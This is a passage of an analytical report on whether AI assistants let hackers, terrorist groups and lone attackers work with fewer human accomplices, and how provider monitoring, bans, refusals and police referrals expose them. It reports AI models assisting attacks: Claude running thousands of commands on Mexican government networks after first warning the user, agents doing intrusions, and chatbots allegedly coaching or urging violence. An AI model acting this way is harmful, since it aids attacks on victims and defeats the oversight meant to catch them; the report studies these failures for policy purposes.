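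AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found a less skilled attacker the following winter. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that broke into more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. The attacker used AI to plan the attacks and write the tools. AWS judges that this would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team. AI let the attacker work at a team's scale, but the attacker still struggled when a target did not match the plan and gave up on well-protected ones.

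At about the same time, someone used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. In another case, the security company Check Point traced an elaborate piece of malware called VoidLink to one developer who had used an AI coding tool.

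A case from spring 2026 is closer to the groups in this report because the motive was political. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a French-speaking activist targeted 42 entities, including political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. AI agents did much of the reconnaissance and programming. The activist also used AI to build a database with tens of millions of entries, where users could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

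| Case | Number of people, according to investigators | How investigators learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | One | Anthropic investigated use of its own service |
| 600 network devices | One or a small group | Amazon found the attacker's files on an open server |
| Nine Mexican agencies | One or a small group | A security company recovered material from the attacker's servers |
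| VoidLink | One, after an initial estimate of several | Check Point found the malware, then the developer's exposed working files |
| European political organisations | One | Anthropic investigated use of its own service |

Individual attackers have since reached more victims. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies in October, for tens of dollars per company, while a security researcher watched. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies by letting AI agents do the legwork, which suggests that attackers needed less skill than in the 2025 extortion case.

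### How many people were really involved?

Investigators infer the number of attackers from digital traces and can get it wrong. In the Mexican case, Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) refers to a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. Both rely on the same security company, Gambit.

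Check Point's experience with VoidLink shows how hard it is to tell how many people made a piece of malware. The company's first report, Check Point Research's *VoidLink*, credited the malware to several highly skilled developers, and it looked like months of work by a team. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026), files the developer had exposed by mistake then revealed a single author. Investigators used to treat good code as a sign of a large or well-funded group, but AI has made it a poor guide. They could now also make the opposite mistake and credit one person with the work of several people who share an AI agent.

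The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links several ChatGPT accounts to one Russian-language operator. The accounts also appeared to have ties to criminal groups, because someone had posted evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for those groups. The operator may not have needed colleagues to write the code, but he still had contact with other criminals who could expose him.

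Someone who hacks alone may also depend on others to sell the data or collect the money. In its 2026 cases, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. A partner who handles the money may put the hacker at as much risk as one who writes code.

Other groups in the same report used AI but did not shrink to one person. In one theft by suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to about 200 organisations, but the affiliates remained part of a larger criminal network. A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates used agents to run several projects at once against about fifty organisations. These groups seem to have used the extra labour to attack more targets. AI could still have kept them smaller, because they might have needed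 more members to do this without it.

### Which cases come to light?

Several of these attackers were discovered through their own carelessness. Amazon could read the attacker's plans because they were on a publicly accessible server, and the beginner Fadilpašić describes left serious holes in his own work. Having agents that could break into other people's computers did not make the attackers good at operational security.

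The sample probably exaggerates how careless such people are, since careful ones are harder to find. Check Point Research notes that the more capable criminals leave far fewer traces in open forums. Providers' reports have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Attack Navigator* analyses 832 accounts that the company banned over a year for malicious cyber activity, so it cannot include accounts that nobody detected. Anthropic also cannot see what criminals do with other companies' models.

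Published cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse, so they show what one person can do with AI but not how many people do it. AI companies and security firms can also benefit from dramatic accounts.

### Hiring strangers instead

Many criminals did not need a team to hack even before AI assistants, so a team is not always the right comparison for one person using AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) explain in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that since the 2000s hacking has become an industry in which people sell tools, access to hacked systems and technical help. Someone with little skill could already buy most of what an attack needed from strangers, without recruiting anybody.

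Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels to see whether AI had changed this, and found little sign that it had. Beginners got less from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts, while people who could already program used AI to save time. The clearest effects were in fraud and fake social media accounts, which criminals had already largely automated. AI safeguards frustrated many users. Newcomers valued the company of other hackers, which an assistant would not replace, as much as the knowledge they gained.

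This evidence is useful because it does not depend on what AI companies choose to publish. But the study quotes no posts from after 2025, and RAND's test of agents and most of the cases above came later. People who use AI successfully may also have little reason to say so on a forum. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that anyone with a method that worked could win status or customers by showing it off.

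Agents have an advantage over ready-made scripts because they can write a new script for each target. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on code that better programmers had written, even for known weaknesses. If an agent can write that code on demand, a lone hacker has fewer reasons to deal with other criminals.

Suppose a hacker buys from three criminal sellers and then replaces them all with an AI agent. The plot still has only one member, so counting members would show no change. But the number of criminals who know something about the hacker has fallen from three to none, and any of the three could have cheated the hacker, kept records or talked to the police. The AI provider may still notice the hacker, and none of the published cases shows whether that risk is greater than the risk from the sellers.

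Criminals who buy AI access from other criminals lose part of this benefit. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their account details.

### What carries over to physical attacks?

Hackers can try many targets and exploit whichever ones they get into. If an attack succeeds against one target in 100, someone who tries 300 unrelated targets has about a 95% chance of at least one success, and each failure does them little harm. A group planning to attack one particular building can't spread its attempts this way, and a failed attempt may end in an arrest. The Amazon attacker's habit of moving on from difficult targets would be of little use to such a group.

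An agent also gets quick feedback from a computer and can correct its mistakes, whereas in a laboratory it depends on what its user reports. Hacking therefore shows how the tradeoff changes when AI can do the labour, but most violent plots still need physical work. A group could use an agent to raise money by fraud or to find information about its victims, as the French-speaking activist's database might allow, but the agent would replace only the members who did that work.

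Attacks on computers that control physical equipment are an exception, because nobody has to be at the scene. One of AISI's two simulated attacks was on an industrial control system. In a real case, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in people's homes. The evidence from hacking applies much more directly to this kind of sabotage, although an intruder may still need to understand the equipment to cause serious harm.

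## What have violent groups and attackers done with AI?

Until July 2026, most public evidence of terrorists using AI concerned propaganda, which outsiders can see online. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, then published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, one of the first field studies of AI use inside an active terrorist organisation. She had conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members told her that commanders consulted AI before, during and after operations.

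Former members of both of Boko Haram's rival factions said they had used ordinary commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. One faction, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), belongs to Islamic State's international network, while the other, JAS, does not.

Press accounts disagree about when Juelich did the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), which quotes Juelich directly, dates them to 2025 and 2026. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) supports the later dates, reporting in July 2026 that the interviews had taken place over the past year. The earlier dates are probably when the events described in the interviews happened, because eNCA's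 *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, based on an interview with Juelich, says the study covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, with one person able to speak about 2025. Her interviewees were therefore recalling events from months or years earlier, when chatbots were much weaker than today's.

### A department for AI

The factions learned to use AI from other people. Former ISWAP members described repeated visits by foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, who trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. A former commander told Juelich that he first saw OpenAI's logo at a workshop like this, in front of a big screen. The trainers brought laptops, set up accounts and gave further help afterwards. Former JAS members said they had also received training, through different contacts.

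Both factions then set up specialist units behind the front line. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts their size at five to twenty people. Members questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. They also managed the accounts and paid subscriptions, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria.

Most fighters could not use the tools themselves. They sent questions up to a commander or the AI unit and got answers back. Small Wars Journal reports that leaders limited access to trusted, trained operators and to certain ranks to keep oversight. Shapiro's theory would predict something like this from leaders who worry about what their members will do. A fighter with his own chatbot could plan an attack that his commander did not want, but having to send his questions through others would reveal the plan.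 Leaders may also have restricted access because they worried that careless users would attract attention, or because they had too few laptops.

The rule also made the few people with access more important to everyone else, which fits Fielding's idea that networks centralise around whoever holds the resources. If that holds here, AI may have made the factions more dependent on a few members. Any one expert now mattered less, though, because several people in a unit could put the same question to a chatbot, and the faction would lose less know-how if a specialist died.

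### More staff and more contacts

Juelich's interviewees said the factions assigned staff to AI, invited foreigners to teach them and relied on contacts abroad to keep the accounts running. This is the opposite of what we would expect if an assistant let a covert group do without people, since such a group would drop some of its specialists or avoid recruiting them.

They could do this because they are armed insurgents with camps and thousands of fighters, and the Nigerian army already knows they exist. They still have to hide their locations and their next attacks, but one more person in a camp adds little risk of exposure. A room full of commanders is a tempting target, but the danger may be acceptable to a group that controls its surroundings. A meeting with 30 people and a foreign instructor could be disastrous for a terrorist cell in a city.

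Adding an AI unit would be a much worse trade for a hidden group. At the invented 2% rate used earlier, a unit of five would raise a five-person cell's yearly risk from 9.6% to 18.3%, and a unit of twenty would raise it to about 40%. No sensible cell would do this, and it wouldn't need to. The factions have many commanders with questions and a rule against letting them all ask, but in a cell of five, one member with a phone could do the whole unit's work. The factions' extra staff therefore reflect how a large organisation adopts a tool more than what the tool requires.

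The trainers are harder to explain away, because ISWAP's commanders presumably could have used a chatbot on their own, yet the faction still thought it worthwhile to bring people in from abroad and kept asking them for help. Using AI well for these purposes seems to have involved some tacit knowledge of its own. Juelich suggests that knowledge about AI is spreading between armed groups along the same routes that carried weapons skills and drone knowledge. A group with no such contacts would have had to learn by itself or risk looking for a teacher.

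This evidence comes from 2023 to 2025, and people may need less instruction to use newer assistants. The beginners who have since used AI agents to break into companies' networks seem to have done so without taking a training course.

Everything in the study comes from people who left the factions and later talked. Juelich might have had nothing to report if the AI unit had consisted of one man who never left.

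### What did the factions gain?

Former members thought AI had made them better at fighting, citing more powerful explosives, help with unfamiliar captured equipment and better-coordinated attacks. "Trial and error can kill you," one former fighter told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." Trial and error was also dangerous for Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, who had nobody to ask for help.

A former fighter came close to saying that AI could let fewer people do the same work. He said his group had once sent 200 men on an attack because it had them, and 60 were killed. With the help of AI, he said, it learned that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. But if 20 men go and 180 stay in camp, the group still has 200 members who could defect, be captured or talk. The lesson might matter more to a small cell, which could avoid recruiting the other 180. The story doesn't show whether advice about a battle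 would apply to a cell's plans.

In another account, a former ISWAP member told Juelich that the idea for overcoming a physical obstacle around army bases came from a film and that AI explained how to do it. The fighters practised repeatedly before they tried it in an attack. *The handler was the app*, a commentary by former US State Department official Dexter Ingram, adds that mechanics had to modify the equipment. The chatbot replaced whoever might have explained the method, but the faction still needed mechanics, fighters and somewhere to train before it could use the advice. This is close to Chan and colleagues' suggestion that AI would help organised groups more than individuals.

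AI also helped commanders review failed attacks. This could help leaders judge whether an attack failed through bad luck or poor work, which Shapiro and Siegel describe as difficult. A chatbot can suggest explanations that a commander had not considered. But its analysis depends on what people report, and the survivors of a failed attack have reasons to give accounts that protect themselves. Asahara's followers exaggerated their progress to him, and an assistant's analysis based on their reports would have been wrong too.

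Juelich did not try to measure how much the factions gained from AI, and according to HSToday she does not claim in her study that AI made possible any attack they could not otherwise have carried out. ASIS International quotes a stronger passage, according to which several improvements together enabled complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". These statements are compatible if the passage means that AI helps most when it improves several parts of an operation at once. The passage does not prove that AI was necessary, because former fighters who describe what their group did with AI can only guess what it would have done without it.

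### Testimony without a comparison

Former members are probably the best available source, and Juelich was well placed to find them. *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), an item from MCAC, Maryland's intelligence-sharing centre, quotes her as saying she had worked on the case for almost a decade and still needed to build a lot of trust before people would talk. However, the 27 people she spoke to can't be counted as independent witnesses, because several may have attended the same training session or heard the same stories about it. Some may have exaggerated a dramatic new technology to interest a visitor, and others may have played down their own part. Ingram points out that Juelich had testimony but no server logs.

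The details that matter most for the tradeoff are probably the most reliable. A former commander is likely to remember whether his faction had an AI unit, who was allowed to use it and whether foreigners came to teach. He is much less able to judge how much a chatbot improved an explosive, because he saw only some of the results and the makers were gaining experience anyway. Members of rival factions, trained through different contacts, described similar arrangements, which is also some reason to believe them.

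AI companies could in principle compare these reports with their own records, if they could identify the user accounts that the factions used. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold part of the relevant information but have no safe way to combine it. She proposes a centre where they could do so.

Even with perfect records, the cause of the improvement would be uncertain. The foreigners who taught commanders to use chatbots came from a network with long experience of war, and may have passed on other skills during the same visits. The factions were also getting better at using drones. Comparing attacks before and after the training would mean attributing any gains from these other sources to AI.

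Training reached some commanders before others, so a better comparison would be between those already trained and those not yet trained. Suppose the share of failed attacks fell from 40% to 30% among trained commanders, and from 40% to 33% among untrained ones over the same period. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the training could explain at most about 3 points of the 10-point drop. They probably were not alike, since leaders chose whom to train and may have picked the most able. The 3 points would also include the effect of the instructors as well as the chatbots.

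There is also no comparison with ordinary internet access. Juelich told the news agency AFP that chatbots offered something new because people could ask specific questions and get step-by-step instructions. A test by Tech Against Terrorism gives this some support. Ingram reports that the organisation put about 2,500 prompts based on real cases to 27 leading models, and that about a third of the answers gave more useful help than a search engine would have. The test covered only single questions in English, and it does not show that Boko Haram's commanders got more from chatbots than they would have from a search engine.

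### The case that little has changed

Two months before Juelich's study came out, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. They asked what AI allows terrorists to do that they could not do before. They found that it makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but saw limited evidence that it significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. They also warned that focusing on imagined catastrophes takes attention away from existing threats. For example, President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks in 2009, but according to the article, nobody has since confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

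Juelich's study weakens several of Glazzard and colleagues' supporting claims. They suggested that terrorists had made little use of AI because it might be of little help with operational problems, or because groups might fear surveillance. In a note, they also cited an unpublished observation by the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI and had no operational need for it. But according to Juelich's interviewees, two jihadist factions had by then been using it for operational problems for about two years. HSToday reports that one interviewee said members turned to a chatbot whenever something was unclear.

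The article also describes poor internet access as a limit on AI's spread. Only 13% of people in Chad, which borders the area where Boko Haram fights, were online in 2025. Poor access would hold back scattered individuals more than an organisation. If a faction can get one unit online and send it questions, its other fighters' lack of a connection hardly matters.

Third, Glazzard and colleagues claimed that jihadists would be wary of AI because they prize religious authority and are unlikely to think an algorithm can speak for God. The former commander who provided Juelich's title, "God has helped us, and so will AI", evidently saw no conflict between his faith and using AI. Their claim still largely holds because it was about propaganda and persuasion, and a man may refuse religious guidance from a chatbot but still ask it how to repair an engine.

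Glazzard and colleagues' main conclusion also holds, at least as they worded it. The factions' weapons remained conventional, though some former members were open to weapons that could kill far more people. Most of the gains former members described came from doing familiar things better, an efficiency that Glazzard and colleagues had already acknowledged. The choice of AI also fits their view that terrorists favour cheap, accessible and adaptable technology. The CSIS brief similarly describes AI's expected effect on terrorism as "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

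AI could cause many more deaths without the "fundamental" change in terrorism that is disputed here, because an efficiency gain for a large organisation can do more harm than a new capability for a small one. Conflict involving Boko Haram has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, according to ASIS International. If an insurgency kills 2,000 people a year, for example, a tool that makes it 5% deadlier would cause 100 more deaths a year.

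Glazzard and colleagues also relied on a literature that had hardly looked at operational use. They cite a systematic review of 28 studies of AI and terrorism, only one of which briefly mentioned what terrorists gain from easier access to information. So few people had looked for evidence of operational use that the lack of it means little. Juelich looked for evidence by asking people.

Their article's idea of a "false affordance", something a tool appears to offer but does not deliver, is nevertheless a useful check on her findings. A commander who follows a chatbot's advice and wins may credit the chatbot for a victory he would have had anyway. The factions' investment in AI shows that their leaders believed in it, but it is weaker evidence that AI worked. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke likewise criticise the habit of treating violent extremists as naturally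 quick and skilful adopters of new technology.

### Attackers without an organisation

Evidence about people who attacked outside an organisation comes mainly from police and courts. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and had discussed the plan with Sarai, a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. Investigators recovered thousands of messages between him and the chatbot, which prosecutors used in court. A judge sentenced him to nine years for treason and other offences.

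Sarai's messages encouraged Chail but supplied no skill that he would otherwise have needed an accomplice for. If the chatbot replaced anyone, it was a confidant. That could still help keep a plan secret, because lone attackers often tell someone what they intend, and a friend who hears the plan may call the police. A person who confides in a chatbot instead avoids the risk of being reported by a friend. One case cannot show whether people confide in chatbots instead of friends or in addition to them.

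For some time Chail's case was almost the only one of its kind. In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, published a report on the threat from generative AI. According to Joshua Nair of the news site LADbible, Hall knew of only one case in which a chatbot had joined in a conversation about planning an attack. Hall acknowledged that the lack of such attacks "could suggest the whole issue is overblown".

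On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a vehicle that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police found his notes and writings, along with questions he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts. If so, he could have found the same information through an internet search, though more slowly. Nothing the police made public suggests that, without ChatGPT, he would have looked for an accomplice, and a special forces soldier had less need of one than most people.

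In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus died when he set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. The FBI said records from an AI chat application showed he had looked for information about explosives. Prosecutors also charged a friend, Daniel Park, with supplying him with materials, but Park died in custody that June, before any trial. On the prosecutors' account, Bartkus had a human accomplice as well as an AI assistant. The case illustrates a limit on replacing human accomplices with AI, because the assistant could answer questions but could not obtain materials or send them to him.

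Chat records like these are useful because they show what a person asked and when, which memories of a conversation seldom do. They are less useful for working out what the person would have done without the assistant. To tell whether an assistant replaced an accomplice, investigators would need signs that the attacker had stopped looking for help from people, or had dropped an earlier plan because they lacked a specialist. The public accounts of these cases include no such signs.

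### More cases, or more chatbots?

The number of known cases has grown since then. Small Wars Journal cites research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that the number of documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly during 2025. Ingram reports that by July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 30 public cases in which AI had assisted terrorism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths.

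Some increase in plots involving AI was inevitable because far more people now use chatbots. If 100 people plot attacks each year and the share who use a chatbot for anything rises from 5% to 50%, the number of plots involving AI rises from 5 to 50, even if AI helps none of them. Investigators have also learned to look for chat records, so they will find AI use that they might previously have missed. Counting the deaths in these cases doesn't measure AI's effect either, since an attacker who asked a chatbot a trivial question might have killed just as many people without it.

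A more informative count would record what the plotters asked AI for and how many people took part. It would also include plots that police stopped early, because AI might help someone begin a plan without helping them carry it out.

A disputed case from Florida raises a different possibility, that a chatbot could itself push a user toward violence. In September 2025, Jonathan Gavalas, 36, drove armed to a storage facility near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that did not exist. He died by suicide three days later. His father is suing Google, alleging that its chatbot Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was conscious and captive, told him to cut off his family and sent him on missions. Google says that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that it identified itself to Gavalas as AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. As of July 2026, no court had ruled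 on the claims.

If the allegations are true, the chatbot gave Gavalas a motive and instructions, much as a recruiter might. Amodei worried about people who already want to kill but lack the ability, whereas Gavalas's wish to kill would have come from the conversation. Ingram points out that investigators had no recruiter, cell or online forum to discover, so only someone close to Gavalas could have noticed. He cautions that the overwhelming majority of cases still involve recruiters and groups.

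## Does an AI assistant expose its user?

Google ran the chatbot that Jonathan Gavalas talked to, so it was in a position to notice his conversations even if nobody close to him did. A company that hosts an assistant can make it refuse requests, keep records of what users write and report users to the police. This is the most serious objection to the substitution argument. A covert group that replaces a specialist with an assistant has one fewer person who might talk, but it also gives a company a written account of part of its plan.

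### What providers look for

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles violent ChatGPT users. Software scans what people write and how they behave for signs of misuse. Trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context and decide whether the user has broken the rules, might commit violence or poses little risk. If the offence calls for a ban, OpenAI tries to immediately close all of the user's accounts, though the user can appeal.

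Staff investigate only a small number of cases in more depth, and they notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have named a target, a method and a date. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation in which someone is fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

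Anthropic also combines automated monitoring with human review and has reported users to the police. But Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold.

A refusal makes a covert group less competent but does not expose it. A ban takes away the group's assistant and also warns the group that somebody has noticed it. Only a report to the police creates the risk of exposure used in the earlier break-even illustration, where the yearly risk from an assistant that replaced three members had to be below about 5.9% for the group to be safer. If a provider noticed half of all such groups in a year and reported a tenth of those, the risk would be 5%, just under that limit. If it reported half of the groups it noticed, the risk would be 25%, far higher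 than the risk from the three members.

OpenAI has published neither of these shares, but it said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, this is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. Almost all users are harmless, so such a low rate could mean that OpenAI catches most of the few who are planning an attack or that it misses most of them.

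Conversations also leave records that investigators can request later, as they have after several attacks by individuals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's report for the previous six months lists 75 requests for content, 224 for other user data and 10 emergency requests. The company disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests.

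Investigators normally need a reason to suspect someone before they ask for such records, so the records may be more useful for widening an investigation than for starting one. If police had already arrested one member, a group's questions to an assistant could be as revealing as ETA's captured papers.

### People reported before any attack

OpenAI supports its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots with two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI passed the information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man denies guilt through his lawyer, who says investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so police must have arrested him around 20 June, before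 the quarter that the figure of 200 covers. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

Brinsa describes two cases in which Anthropic reported a user to the authorities. On a Friday in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic banned the account and called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested or charged him. About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company alerted the authorities. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she faces a felony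 charge.

Nobody can tell from these accounts whether any of the three would have hurt someone. A referral that prevents an attack looks much like a false alarm, because no attack follows in either case. The accounts do show that if someone confides in a chatbot instead of in a friend, a company may report them.

If the threat in San Francisco had been serious, the man would have had more than three days to act on it before anyone called the police. A delay that long would matter less for a plot that takes months.

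All three were individuals who had talked about killing people, whereas the substitution argument is about groups that use an assistant for its expertise. The best evidence that an assistant can expose a group comes from non-violent operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a much larger operation. Its operators had built a fake Israel-based think tank, a website of copied and misattributed academic work, and an index that flattered Russia. Much of this did not depend on ChatGPT, but the operators' use of ChatGPT helped reveal it.

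Boko Haram is a strong counterexample. Its factions reportedly used commercial chatbots for about two years, so either the companies did not notice or their response did not stop it. However, the Nigerian army already knew about the factions, so a report to the authorities would have harmed them less than it would harm a hidden cell.

Using AI can also create contacts that outsiders can observe. In Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), two researchers describe extremists discussing AI in messaging channels and sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, adds that planners in conflict zones used to contact potential attackers over social media, and that lone actors now get some of the support these planners gave from chatbots. He does not think chatbots have replaced the planners. Where a chatbot does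 replace a planner, the AI company may be the only outsider able to see the conversation, which intelligence agencies could once have picked up by watching the planner.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

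O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company's software had detected the account in June 2025. The letter says staff reviewed the account for a breach of the rules and a possible referral, then banned it but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for telling the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology policy clinic, says the conversations had described scenarios involving gun violence. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the police confirmed OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting.

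The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI later found that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed. Refusals, the other measure short of a referral, may also have failed. In *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, Karadeglija (2026) mentions media reports suggesting that ChatGPT had coached her.

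O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the account if it discovered it today. The company seems to have started these changes before the shooting, because the letter, written sixteen days after it, says OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago". Even so, it did not report the account it had already banned. A company that lowers its threshold can miss people it has already dealt with unless it also reviews its old cases.

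The case also shows a problem with waiting to report a user until a threat is imminent. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and Smith and colleagues' figures suggest that plots by groups often take longer. At any given point in such a plan, violence may not be imminent. But an early report gives the police less to act on, and nobody knows what Canadian police would have done with one in June 2025. They might have prevented the shooting, or visited a teenager who had committed no crime and closed the file.

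In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in writing for not telling the police about the banned account, CP24 (2026) reports. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and The New York Times (2026) reported another 30 from survivors in September.

### When should a company call the police?

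The lawsuits argue that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account. It is uncertain whether Canadian law already requires this, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). A government bill, C-34, would make companies report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police. British Columbia's attorney general has gone further and asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026)).

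The case for a duty to report is that a company may be the only outsider who knows about a threat, and it has reasons to stay quiet, since customers may leave a service that reports them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, warns against making reporting the main remedy and would rather have companies design safer products. It argues that companies would have to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that a report comes only when harm is already close. It also mentions OpenAI's reason for holding back on reports, which is that young people could be harmed if police turned up unannounced at their door.

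The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes a related objection, that unclear rules and heavy penalties could push companies to send false alarms to the police as a precaution. This is plausible because a company that misses a killer faces lawsuits and public anger, while a mistaken report mainly harms the user.

More than a billion people use AI, so even a very accurate detection system would produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a billion users are planning serious violence. Software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Staff then review the flagged users and refer 80% of the plotters and 0.1% of the others.

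| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by software | 900 | about 1,000,000 |
| Referred to the police | 720 | about 1,000 |

Even with such careful reviewers, about 58% of the referrals concern people who were not planning anything. Staff have also read the private conversations of a million more people. If reviewers wrongly referred one in a hundred of the innocent people they reviewed, the share of mistaken referrals would rise to 93%. With a stricter threshold, staff would make fewer mistaken referrals but miss more plotters. If they referred half of the plotters they saw and one in ten thousand of the others, only 18% of referrals would be mistaken, but 550 of the 1,000 plotters would go unreported.

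Some of the people in the right-hand column may need help, even if they are no danger to anyone. If users learn that a company may report what they write, some who are angry or frightened may stop confiding in a chatbot, which then couldn't direct them to a friend, a doctor or a crisis line. The harm from a mistaken report also depends on how the police respond, since a welfare visit does much less damage than a criminal charge.

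Bill C-34 would require companies to disclose their criteria. This would let a regulator check whether a company follows its own rules, but it would not settle where the threshold should be. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans.

### How reliable are refusals?

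Refusals can work without anyone identifying the user, which is an advantage over referrals. A group that cannot get an answer must do without the knowledge or find a person who has it, which brings back the tradeoff between secrecy and competence. But refusals are far from reliable. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the July test of 27 models mentioned earlier, found that 57% of responses were full refusals and about a third gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

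In a separate Canadian audit, *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four popular chatbots in longer conversations about a wider range of harms. They found a similar failure rate, with roughly one attempt in three ending with harmful content. Protection varied widely between companies, so the weaker ones could do better with existing methods.

Neither result shows how much more dangerous a user would become. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, and that AI mainly makes this faster and easier. Dass doubts that AI alone would make an attack succeed.

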